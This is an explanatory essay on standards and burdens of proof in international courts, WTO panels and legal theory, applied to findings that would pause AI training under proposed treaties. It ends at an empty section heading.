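# Standards of proof in international courts and tribunals as models for AI trigger findings

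## What a standard of proof is, and what an AI trigger finding must establish

A standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker treats a disputed fact as established. International courts, trade panels, arbitral tribunals and United Nations inquiries have developed several such standards, some strict and some lenient, in cases about genocide, bribery, food safety and chemical attacks. Some researchers now propose treaties under which governments would stop the training of an AI system once somebody finds that it has a dangerous capability. Whoever makes that finding will also need a standard of proof, but the drafts so far contain almost nothing about what it should be.

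People often confuse the standard of proof with two other rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the standard is not met, and the standard of review determines how closely a court re-examines another body's judgement. Suppose a landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit because of a burn on the kitchen worktop, and the tenant replies that the burn was there when she moved in. The standard of proof requires the adjudicator to think it more likely than not (a little over 50 per cent, as a probability) that the tenant made the burn. If neither side took photographs on moving day and the adjudicator cannot tell, the tenant gets the money because the landlord has the burden of proving the damage. The burden matters here only because the evidence ran out; a dated photograph of an unmarked worktop would have settled the dispute without it. If the landlord appeals, the standard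 of review determines whether the appeal officer weighs everything afresh or asks only whether a sensible adjudicator could have reached this result. Under the narrower review, she can think the adjudicator was probably wrong and still leave the decision alone.

### The courts, panels and inquiries

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It decides whether one state has broken its obligations, and its judgment binds both sides and cannot be appealed. It has no police, so if the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can turn only to the UN Security Council. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, does similar work under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mostly in disputes between states over matters such as seized ships, fishing or pollution. Its judgments bind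 the parties, and it can also issue binding interim orders while the parties set up another tribunal to hear the case.

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), one member government complains that another's trade measure breaks WTO rules, and a panel, usually of three people, decides whether it does. A government that loses must change the measure or face retaliation that the WTO authorises. Since the end of 2019, however, losing governments have been able to stall by appealing, because the appeals body has too few members to hear cases. Arbitral tribunals are closer to private courts. The parties set one up for a single dispute, commonly between a foreign investor and the state that hosts the investment, or between two companies. The arbitrators decide whether one side broke a treaty or a contract and what it owes, and courts in most countries will enforce the award.

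The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its prosecutor brings charges after a referral from a member state or the UN Security Council, or on the prosecutor's own initiative with the judges' permission. Conviction normally means prison. UN fact-finding missions investigate and publish reports but cannot convict anyone. The UN Human Rights Council usually creates them by vote, and a few appointed experts carry out each one. The reports are not binding, though prosecutors and courts may later draw on them.

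### The four parts of a trigger finding

A trigger finding is a formal decision that an AI system has, or will soon have, a capability that a treaty names as the condition for halting training. The idea grew out of if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and development waits, if necessary, until they are. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains these commitments, which its author helped develop in 2023. Early discussion mostly concerned voluntary promises by companies, but the same form works for a regulator or a treaty.

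Any trigger finding consists of a threshold text, evidence, a finder and a consequence. The threshold text describes the capability. In the primer's main example, a model meets the threshold when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give him "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The evidence comes largely from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do. Ideally, evaluators would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing the weapon. Evaluators can instead use a harmless pathogen or ask the model biology questions, but each substitution requires more inference from the easier task to the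 real one. The finder is whoever has authority to declare the threshold met, which is the company itself under a voluntary policy and an international body under a treaty. The consequence is what must then happen, anything from tighter security to a halt in a whole class of training runs.

The standard of proof is separate from the threshold text, though the two are easy to confuse because both can involve probabilities. "A substantial chance" refers to how often a novice with the model's help would succeed. The standard of proof is how sure the finder must be that the novice has that chance. For example, one finder might be nearly certain that a model gives a novice a one-in-ten chance of success, while another, assessing a different model, might see a one-in-ten chance that it makes success nearly certain. If a treaty regulates only the novice's odds, the certainty required for a finding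 will depend on who sits on the body at the time.

Drafters can therefore build in caution either by lowering the standard, so that weaker evidence suffices, or by moving the threshold, so that there is less to prove. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends moving the threshold by adding a "buffer", so that the protections apply once tests suggest that the capability is fairly near, even if it is not yet clearly present.

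There is a strong case for such a buffer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a halt has to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A state that deletes the model may also be unable to prove to its rivals that every copy is gone. If this is right, a finder who waits for a demonstrated capability will often be too late, so the finder has to establish a forecast. Barnett adds that it may be difficult or impossible to know when governments are reaching the point of no return. This supports his recommendation to act conservatively and early. It is also a problem for trigger clauses, because if nobody can tell when the threshold is near, no standard of proof, however lenient, will make the finding reliable.

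### Trigger findings and breach findings

A breach finding is a decision that a state or company broke an obligation, and it usually carries blame. A trigger finding concerns what an AI system can do. A laboratory may report every training run, admit every inspector and still produce a system that meets the trigger. Another may hide a training run, which is a breach even if the resulting model is harmless and doesn't meet the trigger. A laboratory that withholds its test results affects both findings, because it commits a breach and deprives the finder of evidence on capability.

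The distinction matters when borrowing standards from existing courts, because those courts mostly decide breach or guilt. They demand strong proof before finding that a state committed genocide, or sending a person to prison, partly because the accusation is so grave. A trigger finding accuses no one, though it may be very expensive for the developer. The finder should weigh that expense, but it is a different reason for caution and may justify a different standard.

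### The wording of the drafts

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its main tool for preventing this is a limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article IV of the draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and are open to monitoring. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

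Above the upper limit, inspectors count operations, and nobody needs to establish anything about capabilities. Scher and colleagues "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but they say no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They also point out that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, as with the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In effect, they designed most of the agreement to avoid trigger findings.

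Under Article IV(2)(e), the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency, may order a pause "in the event that monitoring indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The order can cover one training run or a class of runs, and it lasts until the agency "deems it safe" to continue. The clause contains no standard of proof. The closest it comes is the verb "indicates", which could cover anything from a single odd test result to a settled conclusion. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "worrisome". The agency "can" order a pause but does not have to, even if the evidence is overwhelming.

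The draft relies on vetoes instead of a standard of proof. The United States and China, the founding members of the Executive Council, can each block a decision of the technical body. Before a monitored run begins, inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing, and either may refuse. The article doesn't limit the grounds for refusal or require any level of evidence. One unconvinced inspector can therefore stop a run at the start, whereas a pause halfway through lasts only if neither government blocks it. This is odd if the worrying evidence tends to appear during training. The draft's one true rule of evidence concerns intent. If someone develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the Article IV limits, the parties "shall" assume an aim of creating superintelligence. An accuser therefore need not prove intent, but this presumption applies to findings of breach, and the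 draft has no equivalent for findings about capabilities.

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has practically the same pause clause, with a new International Superintelligence Agency as the finder and a council of fifteen states above it. It has more to offer on breach, and the wording varies from article to article:

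- Under Article X, the agency may carry out a challenge inspection of a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", if a majority of the council approves.
- Under Article XI, the council may require a state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions, if it "determines there was a Treaty violation". The article sets no standard for that determination.
- Under Article XII, a state may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or imminently intends to.

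The draft therefore sets an evidential threshold for the use of force but none for an ordinary finding of a violation. The threshold for force also seems low. Credible evidence usually means evidence worth believing, which is less than proof, and Article XII leaves each state to judge it alone. Under the same article, the action must be necessary and proportionate and should be a last resort, but these conditions limit the response and don't require stronger evidence.

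Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that the training violates the treaty, in which case it gives all parties enough information to judge for themselves. If the agency pauses a lawful run because the model's capabilities meet a trigger, there is no violation, so under this wording the other parties would not see the evidence. The clause seems meant to protect trade secrets, but states are unlikely to accept a halt on grounds they cannot examine.

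Both texts are illustrations, so their silence on proof is probably an oversight. The website's draft carries a disclaimer that its writers are "not well-versed in international law", and both texts leave the details of monitoring to unwritten annexes.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, make capability and risk much more central. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a list of recommended provisions without numbered articles. AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would periodically evaluate models above an unspecified compute threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Under its trigger provisions, the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If they "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", the states should ensure that its development is paused.

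Neither sentence names a standard of proof. "Convinced" describes a state of mind, and the provisions do not specify how much evidence should produce it. The two sentences also conflict when tests are ambiguous, leaving the institutes unconvinced that the model is safe but unable to determine that it is dangerous. The developer has then failed to convince them, but nothing has yet happened that requires a pause. Evaluations are so immature, as Scholefield and colleagues themselves stress, that this may well be the usual case, and its outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. They come closest to a measurable test in an optional provision that lets institutes ask developers for a safety case (a structured argument from evidence) to prove that risks stay below quantified levels. Their model is the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage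 to a reactor core. Such a number is still only a threshold, and it leaves open how firmly the developer must prove that the risk lies below it.

The paper also leaves unclear who makes the finding. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions leave the pausing to states. There is no rule for cases where the American and British institutes, say, interpret the same results differently.

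Every pause clause also requires a second finding to end the pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements might relax their limits, and he wants it to be unambiguous when the condition for doing so has been met. He concedes that such clarity generally reduces accuracy, since progress in safety research is hard to reduce to a clear-cut test, and that even with a clear condition it may be hard to produce evidence that all signatories trust. The same difficulty arises at the start of a pause, and "deems it safe" is no more precise than "worrisome".

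### Whether any such treaty is in force

As of December 2026, no treaty in force halts AI training in response to a capability finding. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no such trigger.

Both the Berkeley researchers and Scholefield's group regard the United States and China as indispensable, and those two governments have agreed to a dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that it would meet by November. The "superintelligence" in its name is the word President Trump and his officials use for AI in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen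 on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims of the talks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports these as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The list includes no threshold, no body to decide whether one has been met and no duty to stop anything, although shared testing practice could one day supply the evidence for a trigger finding.

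After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

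## How the costs of error set the threshold

Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to choose a standard of proof for trigger findings. A finder can make a false positive error, declaring a trigger met when it is not, or a false negative error, failing to declare it met when it is. How sure the finder should be depends on how much worse one error would be than the other. John Kaplan, an American legal scholar, applied this idea to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, summarise his argument that verdicts should reflect expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

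### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a model has the capability in question. Let FP stand for the cost of a false positive and FN for the cost of a false negative. If the finder orders a pause, there is a 1 − p chance that the pause is a mistake, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × FP. If the finder lets training continue, the expected cost is p × FN. A pause is the better choice when

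p × FN > (1 − p) × FP

The right-hand side multiplies out to FP − p × FP. Adding p × FP to both sides gives p × (FP + FN) > FP, and dividing by FP + FN leaves p on its own. The threshold, p*, is therefore

p* = FP / (FP + FN)

Both costs of error are measured against the correct decision. Even a justified pause is expensive, so FN, the cost of failing to pause when a pause was justified, is the harm the pause would have prevented minus the cost of the pause.

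If the two mistakes are equally bad, p* is 0.5. If a false positive is ten times worse than a false negative, p* is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a false negative is ten times worse, p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the finder should order a pause even when the model probably lacks the capability.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number doesn't change the balance. High stakes therefore don't justify a stronger or weaker standard of proof unless they are shown to be higher on one side. A developer who objects that a halt would cost billions has left out the harm that could result from not halting. Kaplow compares the choice to medicine, where doctors reserve a risky and expensive cancer treatment for patients who almost certainly need it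 but may give vitamins to people with only a small chance of benefiting.

The rule stops being useful at extreme ratios. Suppose a false negative is a million times worse than a false positive, as someone might claim if the danger is human extinction. The threshold is then about one in a million, and it is hard to imagine tests good enough to bring the probability for an advanced model below that. The finder would order a pause regardless of the evidence, so the finding would serve no purpose, and the treaty might as well prohibit the training run outright, as Scher and colleagues' compute limit does.

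### Where the courts' standards fall

In ordinary civil cases in England and the United States, claimants must prove their claims on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call a preponderance of the evidence. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains why this standard treats wrongly deciding for the claimant and wrongly deciding for the defendant as equally bad. If a claim for money is true, the claimant has a right to the money, and if it is false, the defendant has a right to keep it, so Leggatt sees no reason to favour either of them.

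Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Dhami notes in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that theorists have derived a threshold of about 0.90 from his ratio. The derivation works if the ratio means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A court with this threshold won't necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. If prosecutors brought only cases in which guilt was 99 per cent probable, the court would convict every defendant, and about one in a hundred would be innocent.

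American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated legal standards into percentages. They answered at training conferences between December 2007 and April 2012, and could answer only in steps of five points. The last column below is p/(1 − p), the cost ratio at which the formula would produce the average answer.

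| Standard | Typical use | Average answer | Standard deviation | Implied FP/FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | Brief police stop | 42.1% | 22.5 | 0.7 |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil claims | 54.4% | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73.4% | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

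The averages for the three trial standards are close to what the theory predicts. The preponderance figure is probably above 50 partly because a judge who meant "just over half" had to choose between 50 and 55. The judges were a convenience sample of conference attendees, but their average for reasonable doubt is close to the 8.9 out of 10 in Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), which reports a mail survey of 1,200 judges, a third of whom replied.

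Individual judges differ more than these averages suggest. About a third of Simon and Mahan's judges put reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, which taken literally would make conviction impossible, and another third put it at 80 per cent. They disagreed most about the weaker standards. For reasonable suspicion, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about 20 to 65 per cent. A drafter who writes "indicates" or "credible information" into a pause clause should expect at least as much variation in how it is read.

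If missing a dangerous capability is ten times worse than pausing needlessly, the threshold is about 0.09. Even reasonable suspicion is far above that, so none of the standards in the table is low enough, and a treaty would need different words or a number. Some evidence favours a number. In mock trials by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the legal definition of the standard made no difference to students' verdicts, but when the researchers gave the standard as 51, 71 or 91 per cent, higher figures led to more acquittals.

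### Why grave charges seem to need stronger proof

Lawyers often say that a grave allegation needs stronger proof, and the International Court of Justice has such a rule. They may mean that grave acts are rare, so the allegation is less likely to be true before any evidence is considered. They may also mean that a wrong finding would do more damage, so the threshold itself should be higher.

In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann tied the strength of the evidence needed to how rare the alleged event is. The trial judge in that case could not decide whether somebody had abused a child. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, kept the standard at the balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or its consequences. According to 4BC's *Re B (Children)* (2008), a case note from a barristers' chambers, that standard is the only rule of law, and taking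 account of how likely such an event is to begin with is common sense. *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, recalls Hoffmann's best-known illustration, that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in a London park was probably a lioness than to show that it was probably an Alsatian.

An allegation's rarity and the costs of error separately affect how much evidence a court needs. Suppose an allegation has a starting probability of 1 in 100, which is odds of 1 to 99. To make it more likely than not, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to appear if the allegation is true as if it is false. An allegation that starts at even odds needs only slightly favourable evidence to pass 0.5, but it needs evidence ten times as likely if true to reach 0.91. A court that starts at 1 in 100 and also requires 0.91 therefore needs evidence about 990 times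 as likely if the allegation is true. The court may have good reasons for both the low starting probability and the high threshold, but it should recognise that each raises the amount of evidence required.

Rarity also doesn't always justify requiring stronger evidence for more serious allegations. The Law Lords said that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". If a child's injuries could only have been deliberate, for example, abuse is no longer unlikely just because it is serious. The argument from rarity hardly applies to AI capabilities, because the damage a capability could do is almost no evidence of whether a given model has it. Results from earlier and similar models are a better starting point for estimating that.

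The argument from the costs of error applies to AI, but it could lower the threshold. Kaplow notes that in criminal trials, high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. Anyone who wants stronger proof for graver charges must therefore show that gravity increases the harm of a false positive more than the harm of a false negative. For a conviction, the injustice to an innocent person may be enough to show this. Nobody is accused in a trigger finding, so the argument for stronger proof would have to rest on the expense of the pause.

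English family courts act on lower probabilities when the possible harm is worse. In *Re S-B (Children)* (2009), the UK Supreme Court explained that a lower probability justifies immediate action when a child might be killed than when the child might miss school. The gravity of the harm affects only how likely future harm must be. Past facts must still be proved on the balance of probabilities. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines a similar question about preventive sanctions on people who might commit crimes. Several legal systems have not settled the standard of proof for these sanctions, and some scholars propose deriving it from decision theory.

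### Objections to treating proof as probability

The MIT course notes raise the objection that judges and jurors are supposed to find the truth, not to maximise utility. The formula is compatible with this as long as the finder keeps two steps separate. She should estimate p from the evidence alone, and should not lower her estimate because a pause would be expensive. The costs determine only how high p must be before she acts. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends a similar approach, in which judges minimise expected "justice costs".

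A more practical objection is that judges do not compute probabilities. In *In re As.H.*, a 2004 robbery case in Washington, the only evidence against a juvenile was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The appeal court reversed the finding of guilt, relying partly on Simon and Mahan's survey. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Leggatt has some sympathy with this objection. He thinks it makes sense to speak of the probability of a past event, such as how two tossed coins landed before anyone has looked, but that a figure such as 55 per cent usually has no measurement behind it. That is a good reason to keep percentages out of judgments but a weaker reason to keep them out of a treaty, since a finder who can't distinguish 55 from 60 per cent may still see that the probability is well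 above 9 per cent.

Leggatt also argues that a high probability can rest on too little evidence. He asked his audience to imagine that a blue bus has run somebody down and the defendant operates 80 per cent of the blue buses in town. About two-thirds thought this was enough to prove whose bus it was. Leggatt disagrees, because the figure is no guide to who runs buses on that street at that hour. His second example is less convincing. Someone draws 20 marbles from a jar of 100 and gets 13 black ones, then draws a larger sample of 70 and gets 40. Leggatt says the larger sample makes a black majority less probable but gives the conclusion a firmer basis. But if every mixture was equally likely at the start, the probability of a black majority rises from about 92 to about 98 per cent. He confuses the share of black marbles in the sample with the probability that most of the jar is black. The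 bus example still supports his argument, and a treaty could reasonably require a minimum amount of relevant testing as well as a threshold.

Courts in the civil-law tradition, which includes France and Germany, ask whether the evidence has convinced the judge. French lawyers call this *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. Kaplow notes that civil-law countries do not have clearly distinct standards for criminal and other cases, and that scholars disagree about how their standards compare with American ones. An international body would have members from both the civil-law and common-law traditions, who could easily interpret a word like "convinced" differently. Scholefield and colleagues use that word in their proposed treaty. A conscientious judge relying on inner conviction presumably still takes more convincing when a mistake would be worse, but nobody else can see how much more.

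The conjunction problem arises when a court applies the standard of proof to each element of a case separately. In *Re D*, an English case that Leggatt discusses, the judge had to decide whether somebody had turned off a baby's oxygen supply in hospital and, if so, whether the mother had done it deliberately or a student nurse by accident. For illustration, he put the probability that somebody had turned it off at 55 per cent and the probability that, if so, it was the nurse at 60 per cent. A court that took the questions one at a time would find against the nurse, although the probability that she did it was 60 per cent of 55 per cent, or 33 per cent. The same problem could arise with a trigger that requires a model both to design a pathogen and to guide a novice through making it. The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold to the finding as a whole.

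The American evidence scholars Pardo and Allen (2007) would abandon probability as the main account of proof, arguing that courts look for the best explanation of the evidence. According to Allen's *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (2023), the court in a civil case compares the two sides' explanations directly. In a criminal case, there is reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defendant has one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's.

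Comparing explanations is probably closer to what judges do, but it may not remove the difficulties. Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, treat conjunction as a problem for probabilistic theories, but Schwartz and Sober reply that comparing explanations does not avoid it. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees that both theories have the problem but thinks it does not seriously threaten accuracy in either. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts that factfinders compare explanations and sees no conflict with the leading probabilistic theories. If a false negative is much worse than a false positive, the civil test is too strict for a trigger finding, because the finder could not act on the less likely explanation. A drafter could reverse the criminal test, so that the finder orders a pause whenever the test results have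 a plausible dangerous explanation, even if a harmless one is more plausible.

### Effects on behaviour

Kaplow's main argument is that thresholds should also reflect how people respond to them. When courts judge past acts, a lower threshold deters more people from harmful acts, but it also deters some from harmless acts that look similar. The best threshold depends on how many people it deters from each kind of act, which has little to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty. Raising the threshold can even increase the number of wrongful findings, because more people then engage in the harmless acts and end up in court.

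Kaplow treats permission for future conduct differently. When an agency licenses a driver or approves a drug, its decision directly determines what happens next, and his analysis comes close to the formula above. He concludes that the threshold for prohibition should be very low when the conduct could do great harm compared with its benefits. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist. A decision to pause training is mainly a decision about future conduct.

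But prohibitions also affect what people do beforehand. Drug companies, for example, decide how much research to do based partly on how likely they think approval is. Kaplow adds that the threshold influences what evidence the parties produce. A developer who expects slight evidence to trigger a pause has a reason not to run tests that might produce it, so a treaty with a low threshold would also have to require those tests.

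## Who must prove what at the WTO, and who should for AI

An AI treaty must also specify who has to supply the evidence, which WTO panels have been deciding in trade disputes since 1995. In a typical dispute over an import restriction, much of the evidence is scientific, and the government defending the restriction knows the most about it.

### From complaint to ruling

The complaining government first names a provision that the restriction allegedly breaks and presents evidence and legal argument. The panel asks whether these make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win unless the defending government rebuts it. If they don't, the claim fails, even if the defending government has offered nothing. If they do, the defending government must answer with evidence of its own. The panel then weighs all the evidence and argument, including advice from any experts it has consulted, and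 rules.

This order comes from the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997). In July 1995 the United States limited imports of woven wool shirts and blouses from India, using a temporary safeguard in the agreement phasing out textile quotas. India won before the panel but appealed its view that India had to prove the violation, arguing that the United States should have had to justify the limit. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, agreed with the panel. It could not see how any court would work if merely asserting a claim might amount to proving it. Whoever asserts a fact, whether claimant or respondent, must prove it. Once the evidence raises a presumption that the claim is true, the other side loses unless it rebuts it.

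A year later, in *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body corrected a panel that had departed from this order. The United States and Canada had complained under the SPS Agreement, the WTO's rules on food safety and animal and plant health, about a European Communities ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The panel held that the agreement generally puts the burden on the government imposing a restriction, partly because many of its articles begin "Members shall ensure that". The Appellate Body saw no logical connection between a duty to ensure something and the burden of proving it in a dispute. It also rejected as a non sequitur the panel's argument that, because the agreement presumes measures lawful if they conform to international standards, a government departing from those standards must justify itself.

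The same ruling contains the usual definition of a prima facie case, which is one that requires a panel, as a matter of law, to rule for the complainant unless the defending government effectively refutes it. The panel should therefore have asked, for each provision, whether the United States and Canada had made such a case before requiring anything of the Europeans. This mistake alone did not save the ban, because the two complainants might still have made their case.

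Lawyers say that the burden "shifts" to the respondent, which can be misleading. The United States pointed out in the shirts case that a duty to come forward with evidence differs from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the judge remains undecided at the end. A prima facie case clearly shifts the duty to come forward, but it is less clear who wins if the respondent answers and the evidence ends up evenly balanced. Kim, in *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case*, writes that the benefit of the doubt goes to the party that discharged its burden. That doesn't settle the matter if the complainant made a prima facie case and the respondent produced just enough evidence to cancel it out. The complainant loses if cancelling it out counts as rebuttal, but wins if the respondent has to do better than that. Results of AI tests are often ambiguous, so a treaty that borrowed the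 procedure would need to specify which rule applies.

The WTO cases provide much less guidance on the standard of proof. In the shirts case, the Appellate Body said that the amount and kind of evidence needed to raise a presumption will vary with the measure, the provision and the case. A drafter can copy the WTO's order of steps but will have to find the threshold elsewhere.

### Why exceptions put the burden on the respondent

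Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a government to depart from the ordinary trade rules for purposes such as protecting human health. The complainant must first prove that the measure would be unlawful without this defence. The government relying on Article XX must then prove that the measure meets the article's conditions, much as a borrower who says she has repaid a loan should produce the receipt. The Appellate Body explained that such articles are limited exceptions to obligations found elsewhere, and that it is only reasonable for the party asserting a defence to establish it.

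It can be hard to tell an exception from a rule. India said the textile safeguard was an exception because it allowed quotas that the ordinary rules prohibited. The United States replied that many so-called exceptions are better described as rights, and that importing countries had accepted the end of the old quotas in return for the safeguard. The Appellate Body agreed that the safeguard was a fundamental part of a negotiated balance, so India had to prove its misuse. In the hormones case, the panel treated a government's right to choose stricter protection than the international standard as an exception to a duty to follow that standard. The Appellate Body disagreed, and added that a complainant must still make a prima facie case even if a provision is called an exception.

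The wording of an AI treaty could likewise determine who bears the burden of proof, even if the facts about the model are the same. If the treaty permits training unless a model has a dangerous capability, whoever alleges the capability will naturally have to prove it. If it prohibits training above some size unless the developer shows that the model is safe, the developer is relying on something close to a defence. Since judges have disagreed about which provisions are exceptions, stating the burden expressly in the treaty would be safer.

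### A panel may not make the complainant's case

Japan required exporters to test, for each variety of a fruit, whether their quarantine treatment killed the codling moth. The United States argued that one test for each kind of fruit would protect Japan just as well with less harm to trade. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the panel was not convinced by this alternative, but its scientific experts had suggested another, measuring how much of the treatment chemical each variety absorbs. The panel presumed that this would be adequate and found that Japan had broken the rule against restricting trade more than necessary.

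The United States had never argued for that alternative, and had even said that no scientific evidence supported limited testing of absorption. The Appellate Body reversed the finding. It said that a panel may use experts to understand and evaluate the parties' evidence and arguments, "but not to make the case for a complaining party".

*You Shall not Make the Case for the Complaining (or defending) Party* (2007), a post on a trade-law blog, points out that the Appellate Body has given WTO panels conflicting signals. It has told them not to make a party's case, but also that they need not confine their legal reasoning to the parties' arguments. According to the post, nobody at the time could say precisely what making a party's case meant.

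The restriction makes sense at the WTO because only member governments can bring complaints and they decide what to complain about. It would be a strange rule for the Coalition Technical Body in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because that body's own experts would have to assemble the case for a pause. However, a body that gathers the evidence against a model and then judges it may be slow to notice weaknesses in its own work. One remedy is to have inspectors present the case to separate decision-makers, who could question both the inspectors and the developer's experts. The decision-makers could then follow the WTO rule while the agency remained free to investigate.

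### Proving that something does not exist

The SPS Agreement forbids a government to maintain a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". A complainant therefore seems to have to prove that no adequate study exists anywhere. In the codling moth case, the United States complained that this burden was impossible to meet. It had submitted evidence about apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts, and the panel ruled in its favour on those. It had submitted none about apricots, pears, plums and quince. The experts said that their conclusions also held for these four fruits, but the panel considered this insufficient.

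The Appellate Body replied that the United States needed only to raise a presumption that there were no relevant studies. The United States could have asked Japan for the reasons behind the requirement, which the agreement would have obliged Japan to give. If Japan had then failed to produce any studies, that would have been a strong indication that there were none. The United States could also have asked the panel's experts directly, or hired its own. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the duty to give reasons, without which Japan's silence would have been much weaker evidence.

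The United States won on the four fruits under a separate provision, which requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. Japan relied on an assessment from 1996, but the Appellate Body found that it did not mention testing by variety. Nobody had to search the world's scientific literature, because Japan had a duty to hold a particular document and that document was inadequate. An AI treaty could create a similar duty by requiring developers to keep a written assessment of each dangerous capability. A finder could then begin with what the assessment omitted.

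*Japan – Apples* (2003) concerned how far a complainant must go in proving a negative. Japan restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. It required, among other things, a disease-free buffer zone of 500 metres around each orchard and three inspections a year. The United States offered evidence that mature apples without symptoms would not spread the disease. Japan answered that sorting errors or illegal shipments might also let in infected apples, which the United States had not shown to be harmless.

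The WTO Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove its own claims about infected apples. A complainant must make a prima facie case that the measure breaks the rules, but it need not prove or disprove every fact raised in the dispute. The Appellate Body also rejected Japan's argument that the United States had to address every perceived risk, including unlikely and theoretical ones. The United States normally exported mature, healthy apples, the experts had called the risk of handling errors "small" or "debatable", and nothing in the record suggested that any other kind of apple had ever reached Japan from America. Japan's one example of failed export controls involved a different pest, moth larvae, in a shipment to Taiwan.

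The panel had reached its conclusion about the apples by breaking the danger into steps. An apple would have to carry the bacteria, the bacteria would have to survive storage and transport, and they would then have to reach a living host plant. The evidence did not establish that mature, symptomless apples were infected at all, and nobody had demonstrated the last step experimentally, even for infected fruit. This fell short of certainty, but it allowed the panel to find the risk negligible.

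### Diallo and the party that holds the records

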